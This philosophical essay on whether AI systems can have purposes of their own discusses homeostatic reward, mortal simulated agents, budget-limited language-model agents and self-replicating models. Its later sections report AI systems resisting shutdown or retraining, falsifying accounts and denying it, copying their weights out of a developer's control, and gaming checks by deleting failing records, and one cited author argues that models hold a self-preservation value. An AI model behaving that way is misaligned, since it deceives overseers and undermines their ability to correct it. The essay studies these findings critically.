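Reinforcement learning usually attaches a fixed reward to an event, so a meal worth 3 points is worth 3 points however much the agent has eaten. In 2014, the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a rule for animals that makes the reward depend on the state of the body. They call the distance between the body's state and its set point the *drive*, and they define reward as the fall in drive. With a single variable, the simplest version is:

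reward = |set point − level before| − |set point − level after|

Suppose the set point is 10 and a meal raises the level by 3. An agent at level 6 moves to 9, which cuts its distance from the set point from 4 to 1 and gives it a reward of +3. An agent at level 9 moves to 12, which increases its distance from 1 to 2 and gives it a reward of −1. A single rule therefore makes the same meal good for a hungry agent and slightly bad for a well-fed one.

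The rule also ties the pursuit of reward to stability. If an agent's rewards are simply added up, the total depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. An agent that goes from 6 to 9 on its first step earns 3, and so does one that makes the same move nine steps later. But learning programs usually discount delayed rewards. If each step of delay takes off 10 per cent, the first agent still earns 3 and the second only about 1.2. Keramati and Gutkin showed that, with discounting, an agent that collects as much reward as possible also keeps its body as close to the set point as it can over time.

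In an animal, this theory describes a body that already exists, and straying from the set point harms that body whether or not the animal learns anything. A program that uses the rule has only a number for the set point. If the programmer changed that number from 10 to 50, the agent would eat until it reached 50, and nothing would go wrong unless the programmer had also written a rule that ends the simulation at high levels.

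Engineers often combine the two kinds of reward. In *Interoceptive machine framework*, Candia-Rivera (2026) gives each internal variable, such as energy, heat or strain on a motor, a preferred range. The agent's reward is its task reward minus a weighted penalty for leaving those ranges. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent task success from compensating for serious internal trouble, just as it cannot in an animal that has to survive. But subtracting a penalty does not guarantee this. If a task gives 10 points and the weighted penalty for overheating is 6, the agent still gains 4 by overheating. To prevent this, the penalty would have to grow without limit as the motor approached failure. Candia-Rivera does not claim that such a machine would have a purpose in the full sense, and describes the objectives of embodied AI as imposed by design, without genuine concern.

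Horibe and Yoshida (2024) make a more ambitious proposal in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, using the same rule to explain foresight. Researchers who want machines to be curious typically build in a motive such as "novelty is good". Horibe and Yoshida would build in only the motive to keep the internal state within its limits. They would then add a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, and feed it what the agent senses outside itself, what it has just done and how its internal state has changed. In earlier experiments, Jane Wang and colleagues found that networks of this general type can learn to behave as if they were planning with a model of their environment, although nobody had built one into them. Horibe and Yoshida suggest that an agent that has to stay alive could develop both curiosity and such a *world model*, because both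 would help it survive.

This would reproduce in a machine the order Jonas saw in nature, where need came before foresight. It is a hypothesis, and Horibe and Yoshida report no experiments on it. The results they build on came from agents that learned from ordinary task rewards, so a network does not need anything like mortality to develop a world model. To support the hypothesis, an experiment would have to show that an agent that only regulates its internal state explores more widely than one that earns points, or copes better when its surroundings change.

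### An agent whose health only falls

The agent in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* starts with 350 points of health and can never gain any, so it has no set point to return to. In each encounter, a simulated partner makes a request, phrased either politely or in a businesslike way. The agent can answer and appeal for protection, answer and propose protection as a fair return, refuse and appeal, or refuse in silence. It loses 1.75 points for answering, 0.25 for appealing without answering, and none for silence. The partner then either protects the agent from further damage in that encounter or lets it lose about 1 point four more times. All damage increases as health declines, to nearly double. An agent that stayed silent and unprotected would last about 60 encounters.

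At full health, the agent loses about 4 points by staying silent. It loses 1.75 points by answering, plus whatever wear follows if the partner gives no protection. Answering is therefore better if the chance of protection is above roughly 44 per cent. The agent estimates that chance from its own past encounters and chooses the option that gives it the longest expected life. This is Keramati and Gutkin's rule with remaining life in place of distance from a set point.

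In one group of simulated lives, partners tended to protect an agent that appealed after a polite request or proposed an exchange after a businesslike one. In another group, the pattern was reversed. After 60 encounters, agents from the two groups had opposite preferences, which persisted when unfamiliar partners asked new questions. Agents whose partners followed no such pattern developed no shared preference. Adult agents that used what they had learned about phrasing and about particular partners lived 1.4 to 1.6 encounters (5 to 6 per cent) longer than copies that used only overall averages.

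"Learning language" is a generous description of what the agent does. It picks one of four acts, and a fixed template supplies the words. Its partners are all scripted too. It learns which kind of plea works after which kind of request. Its body gives it a reason to care which plea works, in the sense that the outcome changes a number that its later choices depend on.

A further experiment tested the effect of mortality. The researchers continued each of 400 adult agents under three sets of rules, in which damage accumulated until death, health returned to its earlier value after every round, or health never changed. Under all three, choosing the right kind of answer raised the chance of protection by about 0.3. The benefit carried over to the next round only when damage accumulated, but this follows from the set-up, because a reset by definition erases any difference in health. The agents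 with resets or fixed health also worked for an external score instead of remaining life, so it is unsurprising that their choices depended less on their health. The difference was still small, about 0.016 on a scale where 0 means identical choices and 1 means completely different ones. The experiment confirms that the program works as designed, but it does not show that mortality produced anything the designers had not built in.

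The paper calls death in this simulation irreversible, but that is true only within one run. The researchers saved every adult as a file and ran copies of it to their deaths under seven different policies, which no one could do with a mouse. The paper concedes that it implements the absence of a reset only functionally, without a body that physically wears out. It also says that self-production, closure, and norms that come from the system's own organisation would be a stronger realisation, and that it does not attempt this.

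### Language models on a budget

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, tried to give language models a metabolism based on money. They ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, using commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and a smaller model on the researchers' own hardware. Each call to the model reduced the agent's budget, and an agent that used up its budget counted as dead. The agents could send messages, use online services, write programs and take payments. They also kept files that described who they were and how they should act. The software loaded these files into every new session, so an agent could change how it started the next session by rewriting them.

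At first, the software woke an agent every five minutes, and the agent used most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose the name "sami" and rewrote its description of itself around a greeting to whichever session woke next. Later the agents could set the interval themselves, a simple case of a system adjusting how fast it uses its budget in order to last longer, although the researchers had made the first adjustment.

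The budget was meant to make the agents earn their survival, but none earned enough to replace what it spent. They started with a fixed balance of $600, and from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day to keep them running. The first income any agent earned was $5, which a stranger paid for a collection of sami's essays on day 85.

The agents became more active on their own initiative over the period. But in late April the researchers had removed an instruction that forbade self-preservation and had begun telling the agents that they were artificial life. Masumori and colleagues think these changes plausibly caused much of the increase, and say they cannot separate their effect from anything that emerged by itself. The agents could also come across descriptions of the project online. An agent that talks about surviving after reading that it is artificial life may only be acting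 out the description.

The most informative result Masumori and colleagues report is that a model that competently solves the problems it is given is much worse at finding and solving problems that would help it persist. This is partly because websites ask for phone numbers and set tests to keep programs out. The researchers also blame their own system, which at first did not adequately support sustained, self-directed work. At least in this case, attaching a cost to every thought did not make a capable model good at keeping itself going.

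Even a profitable agent would differ from a bacterium. It would buy computation with its earnings much as an animal gets food, but the company that owns the model would still make and maintain the model. The agent's activity produces only its notes and its descriptions of itself. Its death is also reversible, because the files remain and anyone who pays can restart it. Masumori and colleagues do not claim closure or self-production for their agents.

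### Programs that build their successors

An organism can also continue through its offspring. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built very small language models that reproduce. Each carries a text that serves as its genome. When a computer runs this text as a program, it trains a new model to repeat the same text. When prompted with a fixed phrase, the new model writes out the genome, which can then be run to train another model. A surrounding program that Hintze calls "the box" runs the code and gets the text from the model, but never inspects or edits a genome. Copying errors arise because a language model chooses each character at random, weighted by its probabilities.

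The first genome was 1,791 bytes long and built a network of about 1.2 million adjustable numbers. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring from each. The numbers of exact copies were 14, 15 and 14. Every copying error was fatal, usually because it broke the program.

To see whether such models could evolve, Hintze designed one that copied itself poorly and released a population of 100. Each model could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation for training and producing offspring, with each offspring taking one trillion. The ancestor needed 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 offspring, but only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, the figure had risen to 92 per cent. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, one that widened the network and one that made it learn faster.

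Nobody had rewarded accurate copying, but poor copiers left few descendants that could reproduce. In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen parents by how few resources they used to replicate. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population was extinct one generation later. Hintze had set the standard of low resource use, whereas the standard of leaving offspring that can themselves reproduce comes from replication itself. Of all the language models built so far to persist, those in the later run therefore have the best claim to a norm that no designer wrote down.

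A model that copies itself badly does not detect and correct the problem. It leaves fewer descendants, so the correction happens in the population. No single model therefore has adaptivity or regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in the way the definition of agency requires. Nor does any model rebuild itself. It builds a successor, and its own weights do not change after training. Someone who accepts Moreno and Mossio's answer about salmon, that closure can extend across generations, could reply that the lineage is the right unit to consider.

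The lineage depends on the box. Hintze answers that no organism builds itself from nothing, since humans need amino acids from food and viruses need a host's entire machinery. The comparison with viruses is apt, but it also shows where proponents of the organisational account would object. The box runs and reads every genome, which a bacterium does with its own polymerase and ribosomes, and nothing in the lineage makes or repairs the box. This does not matter under Hintze's definition of life, which is based on Darwinian evolution.

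Other experiments removed training and let models copy their own weights with small random changes. Many of these populations died out as harmful changes accumulated. In 12 of them, a mutation disabled the line of code that introduced the changes, so the models copied themselves perfectly from then on. They persisted much as a file does when someone keeps backing it up, but they could no longer adapt.

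None of this transfers easily to a capable model. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, a small public model with 0.6 billion weights, train a new network on 2 billion tokens of Qwen's output. Most of the new network's copies of the genome worked, but on tests of knowledge and skill it kept only about a third of Qwen's advantage over guessing. Training it took about two days on a rented data-centre processor.

| System | Does its activity produce what it consists of? | What does failure do? | Who set the variable it defends? |
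|---|---|---|---|
| Di Paolo's robots | No, it only changes connections | Starts rewiring | Di Paolo |
| Simulated self-producing cells | Yes, within the simulation | Breaks up the pattern | The cell's organisation, under the modeller's rules |
| Agents with a set point | No | Ends an episode, if the designer says so | The designer |
| The agent with falling health | No, apart from its record of encounters | Ends a run, though saved copies remain | The researchers |
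| OpenLife agents | Only their notes and self-descriptions | Stops them until someone pays | The researchers |
| Hintze's replicators | It produces a successor, with the box's help | Ends the line of descent | Replication itself, at costs Hintze set |

On the table's questions, the simulated cells are the most like a bacterium, but they can do almost nothing except repair a membrane. The OpenLife agents write essays and run online accounts, but they do not produce most of what they are made of. No system in the table combines self-production with anything like foresight, so these experiments cannot show whether self-production would make foresight an agent's own.

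### Language models that avoid being ended

Ordinary language models have no budget or health to maintain, yet some act to avoid being shut down or replaced when threatened with it in a test. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models play a company's financial manager. Each model read the accounts, calculated the profit and reported it to the board. Its instructions said that it would lose its position if the company made losses year after year, and that perhaps nobody was fully monitoring its work. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three.

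Each model ran the exercise five times. In the profitable years every report was correct. By the final year, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 were reporting a false profit in four runs out of five, and Qwen3 in two. Some of them also overwrote the original accounts. When the researchers confronted them with evidence of this, all except GLM-4.5 denied it. Five runs per model is very few, and comparing good years with bad ones does not isolate the effect of the threat of dismissal, because the models had something to hide only in the bad years.

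Lu and colleagues then wrote 1,000 short scenarios in which an AI system faces a crisis and must choose between a lawful option that may lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that keeps it running. They asked 20 models, most from 2025, to write one thought that users would see and a second, concealed thought that would guide what they really did, and to make a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 92.7 per cent of its concealed thoughts and 0.9 per cent of its visible ones. Grok-4 chose it in 68.2 per cent of its concealed thoughts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 chose it in 2.9 per cent, but refused to answer about a third of the cases.

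These concealed thoughts don't reveal the model's hidden reasoning, because the researchers asked for them, and an instruction to write a public thought and a secret one strongly suggests that the two should differ. Lu and colleagues accept that there is no agreed way to find out what a model really thinks, and they observe that their format effectively turns answers malicious. In a later experiment, they asked three small models for a single thought instead, and the models chose the harmful option less often, though still sometimes. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 45.9 per cent in its concealed thoughts to 4.1 per cent, for Qwen3-8B from 25.8 to 8.2, and for a small DeepSeek model from 14.0 to 6.3.

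One explanation is *imitation of human text*. The models learned from writing that includes managers who falsify accounts to save their jobs and fictional computers that fight for their lives. A model given the part of a threatened manager may continue the story as such stories usually go. This would explain why the format of the question has so much influence. Lu and colleagues also found a pattern in the internal activity of the three small models that was associated with self-preservation. Adding more of this pattern made harmful choices more common, and subtracting it made them rarer. So a representation of acting to survive influences what these models choose. But a model would also need such a representation to write a convincing character, and the researchers say they are not claiming the models have a personality.

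Another explanation is that systems resist shutdown because they need to keep running to finish almost any task. If a task is worth 10 points, and the system has a 90 per cent chance of finishing it if it keeps running and no chance if it stops, avoiding shutdown is worth 9 points. If a replacement would do the task equally well, avoiding shutdown is worth nothing, so on this explanation resistance should fade once the model knows that a replacement will take over. Lu and colleagues point out that developers could produce this resistance to shutdown unintentionally by rewarding finished tasks.

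They have some evidence for it. Adding a statement that fulfilling the model's mission mattered most raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful choices from 8.2 to 46.4 per cent, and the other two models' rates from 4.1 to 9.9 per cent and from 6.3 to 14.1 per cent. Statements about the model's value to society or about long-term benefits had smaller effects. But the statement about the mission also said that shutdown would make the model a useless entity, so it appealed to both the task and self-preservation.

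The false accounts fit this explanation less well. The manager's task was to report the company's results, and the models misreported them to keep the position. They could have been protecting their ability to write later reports, or they could have understood the job as keeping the board happy. Masumori and colleagues mention a similar outcome in an earlier simulation, where language-model agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks and attacked competitors.

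The remaining explanation is *concern for itself*, meaning that the system resists because its own continuation matters to it. It is hard to say what the financial manager's concern would be about. The weights would remain on the company's servers whatever the board decided, and the session was going to end after the last report whether or not that report was honest. The researchers had made up the dismissal, so they had also set the variable that the model was defending. A system can be mistaken about a threat and still be concerned, just as a fish that takes a lure is still hungry. But we know the fish is hungry from the rest of its life, in which it looks for real food when it needs it and stops when it is full.

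Better evidence that a system has concern for its own continuation would be that it responds to real threats to itself across different roles, including when the task would go better if it stopped. Even this would not be conclusive. The agent whose health only falls adjusts its choices to how much life it has left because its designers made remaining life the quantity it maximises.

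## Whether foresight without self-maintenance is derivative

An agent can plan around its own remaining life and still owe that aim to its designers. Theorists who tie purpose to self-maintenance would say much the same about every plan that a present AI system makes. Put together, their claims form this argument:

1. Foresight serves ends. To choose an action for its later results, a system needs a standard that ranks those results.
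2. An end is a system's own only if that standard comes from the system itself.
3. Only a precarious, self-sustaining system has a standard that comes from itself.
4. Present AI systems are not precarious, self-sustaining systems.
5. Therefore, the foresight of present AI systems serves ends that are not their own.

The conclusion follows if "own" means the same thing in every step. Most of the disagreement arises because the word can mean several things.

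### Why foresight needs a standard

Prediction alone does not determine what someone should do. Adlam and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus when the chance of rain is 0.8. Getting wet counts as −10 for her and the exercise as +5, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't. Its expected value is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. If the bus is worth 0, she should take it. If someone else counts getting wet as only −2, walking is worth 3 to him in the rain and 5 in the dry. Its expected value is then 3.4, so he should walk. Both people have the same forecast, and a more accurate one would not determine how much either should mind getting wet.

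In practice, forecasting may be harder to separate from the standards used to judge outcomes. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that a creature that worked out every consequence before considering which ones mattered would never finish. Even in chess, 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give about 4 × 10^88 sequences. Organisms avoid this problem because they mostly notice what bears on their needs. He thinks language models avoid it because they learn from human writing what people find relevant and acceptable. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with a condemnation, as most human authors would.

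If Heylighen is right, a language model's predictions already contain standards. This is compatible with the claim that foresight serves ends, and it suggests that a language model's ends come from the people who wrote its training texts.

### Four ways for a purpose to be derivative

Whether an end is a system's own depends on what would make it someone else's. A purpose can be derivative in at least four senses:

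- *Assigned:* another agent set the goal.
- *Judged from outside:* another agent decides what counts as success.
- *Without stakes:* nothing is better or worse for the system itself if it succeeds or fails.
- *Idle:* the goal does no work in producing the behaviour.

A doorstop's purpose is derivative in all four senses. Somebody put it there, and that person decides whether the door is open wide enough. The doorstop loses nothing if the door slams, and friction holds the door whether or not anyone wants it open.

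Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customers' orders to a new database over two days without losing any. The agent writes a plan into a file. On the first evening it finds that an old billing program is still adding orders to the old database. It estimates that switching over immediately would take two hours, with a 30 per cent risk of losing orders, and that copying everything twice would take eight hours, with a 1 per cent risk. It chooses to copy everything twice. When the second copy fails halfway, it finds out why and tries another method.

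The company set this goal and will decide whether the agent has met it. Nothing seems to be at stake for the agent, since the model's weights stay the same and the session ends whether or not orders go missing. But the goal affects which plans the agent rejects and what it does when something goes wrong. If the company had asked it to finish by midnight whatever the risk, the same estimates would have led it to switch over at once. Fulda asks for this kind of dependence in explanations by goals, where the system would have behaved differently if the goal or the circumstances had been different.

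| | Doorstop | Database agent | Hired translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did another agent set the goal? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though she accepted the job |
| Does another agent judge success? | Yes | Yes | Partly, because she has standards too |
| Is anything at stake for it or her? | No | Apparently not | Yes, her income and reputation |
| Does the goal help to produce the behaviour? | No | Yes | Yes |

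An assigned goal can become one's own, as a translator's can. Children learn to brush their teeth because their parents insist, and most eventually have the goal for themselves. Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes and even choose among tasks, but he argues that whatever they do, they do for some agent outside them. Solicitors and translators also act on behalf of others, though, and they are still agents.

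Autonomy theorists can explain the difference between the translator and the database agent. Barandiaran and Almendros describe their own goal of writing a good paper about GPT as part of a larger network of interests and plans, which ultimately rests on preserving an identity as a philosopher. The translator's job belongs to a similar network in her life. The database agent has no larger set of concerns that the company's orders could belong to.

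So the sense of "derivative" that matters most to autonomy theorists is that the system has nothing at stake. On this reading, premise 2 is that an end is a system's own only if success or failure makes a difference to the system, by a standard that its own organisation sets. The claim that only precarious systems have ends of their own is then much easier to defend. But someone who thinks that a goal belongs to whatever system it guides has no reason to accept this version of premise 2.

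### Dennett's reply that human purposes are derived too

Dennett accepts that artefacts get their purposes from people, but denies that this sets them apart from us. In *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett, 1994), he defends the claim that human beings are "survival machines" for their genes, a phrase from the biologist Richard Dawkins. He was astonished that philosophers dismissed this claim as too radical, because he thought the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

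In an earlier essay, Dennett imagined a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. For some years, Panama issued a coin that such machines also accepted. In the United States, accepting the Panamanian coin is a mistake. If a Panamanian drinks company adopts the machine to take that coin, accepting it becomes correct and accepting a quarter becomes the mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what it is supposed to detect depends on what people want it for.

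Dennett then imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and goes into hibernation inside a robot. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps cooperate with other robots for about four hundred years. She can't supervise it while asleep, so she has to build it to form its own plans. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission. According to Dennett's opponents, all this planning is derivative because the robot exists to protect the sleeper. He replies that our bodies and brains exist because they helped genes to survive, so if the robot's purposes are derivative for that reason, ours are too.

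This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from where a goal came from. A loss function is external to a language model's operation, but organisms did not choose the pressures of natural selection either. One can object that the robot's owner has intentions to pass on, whereas selection has none. Dennett thinks selection can still favour a design for one effect rather than another, as it favoured hearts for pumping blood rather than for thumping, and that this is enough to give a part a purpose.

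Autonomy theorists have a better answer, which concerns the organism's present condition. If a scientist takes a bacterium from a pond to a laboratory, she can use it to make insulin or to train students, but it will still fall apart without food, whatever her plans. The correct coin for the drinks machine, however, depends on who owns it. Human beings can also defeat the "purposes" of their genes without failing by their own standards. A couple who use contraception are not making a mistake like that of a machine that accepts the wrong coin.

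Dennett agrees that our interests can diverge from those of our genes, and his robot's could similarly diverge from the sleeper's. But unlike present AI systems, the robot has to find energy and avoid damage for centuries, so its own activity helps to keep it going. It doesn't make its own parts, but it is more like a bacterium than the database agent is. An autonomy theorist could therefore accept that something is at stake for the robot without accepting the same for the database agent.

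His argument shows that a goal can come from outside a system and still be the system's own. It doesn't follow that human purposes are derivative in every sense, since a person's life may now depend on a goal that came from natural selection.

### Purposes from selection and training

The main rivals to the organisational account of functions are *selected-effect theories*, which define a part's function as what earlier parts of its kind did that explains why the part exists now. Ruth Millikan's work is a well-known development of this idea. A part can have a function in this sense even if no designer intended it and the organism is not currently maintaining itself.

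The same idea might apply to learning, because learning also keeps what has had the right effects. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in comparing learning to natural selection. Feedback affects which dispositions or network weights a system keeps, much as the environment affects which traits become common in a population. If natural selection gives a heart a function, training may give one to part of a neural network.

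Fred Dretske thought that learning could also explain agency. Butlin illustrates Dretske's theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When the bird sees a red pellet, its visual system enters a certain state. Pecking in that state brings food, so the bird gradually learns to peck whenever it is in that state. The state comes to control the pecking *because* it occurs when red pellets are present, and Dretske concluded that the bird then acts on something like a belief that a red pellet is there.

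Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets them, but it does not seem to pursue anything. During training, some of its internal patterns come to correlate with pictures of pandas, for example, and because of that correlation they come to produce the label "panda". Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence requires learning and, he thought, nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had already mentioned learning in artificial networks.

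AlexNet learns by *supervised learning*, in which the trainer supplies the correct answer to each input. AlexNet's answers don't affect which picture comes next. In *reinforcement learning*, a program receives rewards instead of correct answers, and its actions change what it faces next, so it has to learn which actions lead to good opportunities later.

Suppose that a program in a maze can take a door that pays 1 point and leads nowhere, or a door that pays nothing and leads to a room where the next move pays 10. A common method, Q-learning, estimates how much reward will follow from each action. After each step it corrects the estimate by:

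reward + γ × (estimate for the best next action) − (estimate for the action just taken)

γ is a discount on later rewards, say 0.9. The estimates start at 0, and for simplicity the program makes each correction in full. When it first collects the 10 points, the correction for that move is 10 + 0 − 0, so the estimate becomes 10. The next time the program takes the door with no immediate reward, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so the estimate for that door becomes 9. The door with an immediate reward is worth only 1. From then on, the program prefers the door with no immediate reward because it leads to the 10 points.

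Butlin thinks this sensitivity to what actions lead to makes a system an agent. On his view, an agent produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning. The process must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and its function must be to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode. The goal then belongs to the whole system, whereas a heart has only a function. Butlin sets aside the 2009 definition of agency because it focuses more specifically on biology.

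Butlin accepts an odd consequence of his account. Suppose someone uses supervised learning to train a second program to copy every move of the first. The two programs might behave identically in the maze, but only the original would be an agent, because only its learning process was sensitive to where the moves led. He also holds that a program remains an agent after its developers stop the learning, because its outputs still result from the right kind of history.

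Butlin concludes that a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent. In that training, the model's guess about the next word doesn't affect the text it sees afterwards. But developers now also train many models with rewards on multi-step tasks, where one command changes what the model reads next. These models seem to meet his conditions. The case is less clear for a model that has learned only from ratings of single replies. Butlin generally denies agency to programs that just learn which of several slot machines pays best, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. Single replies may be similar, unless each word counts as a separate step.

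If Butlin is right, a system can have goals without being precarious. Autonomy theorists can reply that a history of selection or training doesn't make success matter to the system now. If the developers of the maze program stopped its learning and then reversed the scoring, so that the room that had added 10 points subtracted 10, the program would keep visiting that room. It would be succeeding by the old scoring and failing by the new, but neither would make any difference to the program. The bacteria in Adler's experiments also swam towards chemicals they couldn't use, but a bacterium that finds nothing else will starve.

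The person assembled by lightning in a swamp is an even clearer case. Butlin thinks this person would not immediately be an agent, because they would have no history of learning. But if they were dehydrated when assembled, they would need water straight away. If they then walked to a stream and drank, it would be strange to deny that they were doing something for their own good just because they had never learned anything.

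This reply also raises a problem for the autonomy theorists. Self-maintenance has so far provided only a thin norm, a condition a system must meet to keep going. If "matters to the system" means no more than this, then things can matter to a protocell that has no concern for anything. If it means that the system cares, nobody has shown that self-production is enough for caring, just as nobody has shown that training is. The swamp person is a persuasive example partly because we assume that he or she feels thirsty.

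### Planning as the mark of agency

Deliberative accounts base agency on how a system chooses rather than its history. For Adlam and colleagues, an agent models the world, compares the likely results of different actions, and can reliably choose the best one. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes one essential property, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's own actions. This property is meant to explain the other features of agents, both in nature and in machines.

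There is some reason to think that systems capable of long tasks have foresight. Adlam and colleagues cite a proof by Richens and colleagues (2025) that any system able to perform long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate predictive model of its environment, however it acquired the model. Adlam and colleagues add that a stored list of correct responses would not be a practical substitute. For situations with just 40 features that can each be present or absent, the list would need more than a trillion entries, one for each combination.

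On a deliberative account, the database agent is plausibly an agent, because it estimated the results of two plans and chose between them. A swimming bacterium probably isn't, because it compares the current concentration with the concentration a moment ago but doesn't compare the outcomes of turning and going straight on. Under the 2009 definition, the bacterium is an agent and the database agent is not. Deliberative accounts also fit the hunger striker, who can foresee her own death and still rank it above giving in.

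But these accounts take the ranking for granted. Adlam and colleagues assume that an agent has a fixed set of values or desires. In their example, getting wet counts as −10, and something has to explain why. For the person walking to campus, the explanation is partly that her body gets cold and she needs her books. A program with the same numbers would also recommend the bus, but it has no body or books that could get wet.

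Adlam and colleagues could answer that they set out to describe the kind of agency people show in everyday deliberation, not to explain where values come from. That is reasonable, and they allow that other fields may need other concepts. But this limited aim means that deliberative accounts don't refute the claim that only self-sustaining systems have standards of their own. They show that a system may be an agent, in a worthwhile sense, without sustaining itself.

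### Heylighen's claim that AI is "allotelic"

Heylighen traces values to the need of living systems to keep producing themselves. In his account, natural selection then gave organisms what the psychologist Donald Campbell called *vicarious selectors*, internal mechanisms that reject a bad option before it can do harm. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Humans can also imagine future situations and choose one as a goal in light of their own values. Heylighen calls this ability *autotely*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end".

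He describes present AI systems as *allotelic*, from the Greek for "other" and "end", because they can form goals only as steps towards a goal that a user supplied. He grants that they have "acquired preferences", but says these lack the persistence and force of organisms' "inherent values".

He gives two reasons. The first is that AI systems don't produce themselves, so they have no flow of resources to protect. The second is that people select AI systems for their usefulness, whereas natural selection favours organisms that survive and reproduce. The second reason is weak by itself. Shepherds have bred sheepdogs for usefulness over many generations, but a sheepdog still gets hungry and may leave the flock to look for food. Being selected for someone else's benefit doesn't prevent an animal from having purposes of its own, so the argument depends on the first reason.

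Heylighen points out that if the electricity failed, an AI system would stop and do nothing to restore the supply. This describes an ordinary chatbot well, but it fits the OpenLife agents less well because they could wake less often to save their budget, although the researchers had created that budget.

The claim that an AI system's goals come from its users is also too simple. Heylighen himself discusses *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward through a loophole without doing what its designers intended. Suppose the database agent deletes the records that fail a check so that the check passes. Nobody wanted that, and the agent had no inherent drive to do it. Training rewarded good scores, and the agent learned a way to get them. A goal can therefore be derivative in origin without being one that anyone holds.

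### Systems that track their own continuity

The opposing view is that some current systems already have something like a drive to preserve themselves. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, takes a functionalist view of the mind and argues that current reasoning models have a "functional value of self-preservation", meaning that their internal states carry out courses of action that require their present functional architecture to continue.

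She explains this with the idea of a *mesa-optimiser*, a subsystem that emerges during training and pursues its own objective instead of the one the designers specified. If that objective lies in the future, retraining might replace it before the system achieves it, so the system has an incentive to hide the objective and avoid changes to its weights.

Her main evidence is a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues with Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus. The model learned of a new training objective that conflicted with its existing preferences. In working text that the researchers could read, it considered defending animal welfare, but noted that Anthropic might retrain it for doing so. It wrote that it didn't want to "lose core parts of who I am". In one version of the experiment, the model tried to copy its weights out of the company's control 35 to 80 per cent of the time, compared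 with 0.5 per cent when it had no information about the new objective.

Taken literally, Sekatskaya's definition is too broad, because a dishwasher halfway through its programme also needs its present architecture to continue. A narrower version would require the system to represent its own continuation and to choose actions because they protect that continuation. Claude 3 Opus's behaviour fits that version better, though the model could still be imitating human stories about threatened characters.

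The experiment also complicates the claim that nothing is at stake for a language model. A bad answer ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged, but here the model had grounds to expect that its answers would affect its weights. Being vulnerable is different from being precarious, however. A bronze statue is vulnerable if someone threatens to melt it down, but it will last for centuries if people leave it alone. The weights are vulnerable to retraining in the same way, and they do not run down when the model stops working. So the experiment doesn't refute the premise that present AI systems are not precarious and self-sustaining, but it gives a functionalist a reason to say that a system can have something at stake without being precarious.

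The values that the model protected presumably came from its earlier training. If so, the company that trained the model had assigned them, yet the model defended them against that company. Its purposes may then have been derivative in origin, even though its behaviour no longer followed the company's judgement of success.

Sekatskaya also cites research by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on *J-space*, an internal workspace in Claude models. When the researchers introduced a notice of imminent shutdown, they found markers in J-space for concepts such as "threat" and "survival". She takes this as proof that advanced systems treat their own continued operation as a core preference. But a model would need the same concepts to follow a story about a sinking ship. It would help to compare these results with the response to a notice that another program was about to shut down.

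Sekatskaya calls present models "emergent agents" rather than full agents, and thinks that genuine digital agency will require continuity over time and a stable personality. She and Heylighen could therefore both be partly right. A system may have no metabolism to protect and still act in ways that protect the goals its training gave it.

### What the word "derivative" does not settle

A chess program beats the programmers who gave it the aim of winning. Whether the database agent loses orders depends on how well it plans, not on who set its goal. A system can also have purposes of its own without being capable, as the bacterium shows. Lacking such purposes might explain some weaknesses, such as the OpenLife agents' difficulty in finding ways to earn money, though that experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

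The word "derivative" is also a poor guide to how a system will behave. Heylighen argues that we need not worry about AI systems wanting to enslave or exterminate humanity, because they lack inherent values and the desire for dominance evolved in creatures that competed for resources. This is a good reason to doubt that a language model would seek power for its own sake, but it has little bearing on a system that seeks power or avoids shutdown because that would help it do what someone asked.

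Heylighen thinks that because no system can work out every consequence, we can also rule out the scenario in which almost any goal leads a powerful system to seek resources and resist interference. But a chess program can't examine 10^88 sequences either, and it still protects its queen because a rough estimate shows that losing the queen makes winning less likely. A planning system could make a similarly rough estimate that it won't finish a task if someone stops it.

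He himself describes a milder case, in which an AI system trying to save a user from dismissal might look for incriminating evidence about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. He expects developers to prevent obvious wrongs of this kind by training systems to refuse them. Whether they succeed is an empirical matter and doesn't depend on whether the system has purposes of its own, since the blackmail would serve the user's goal.

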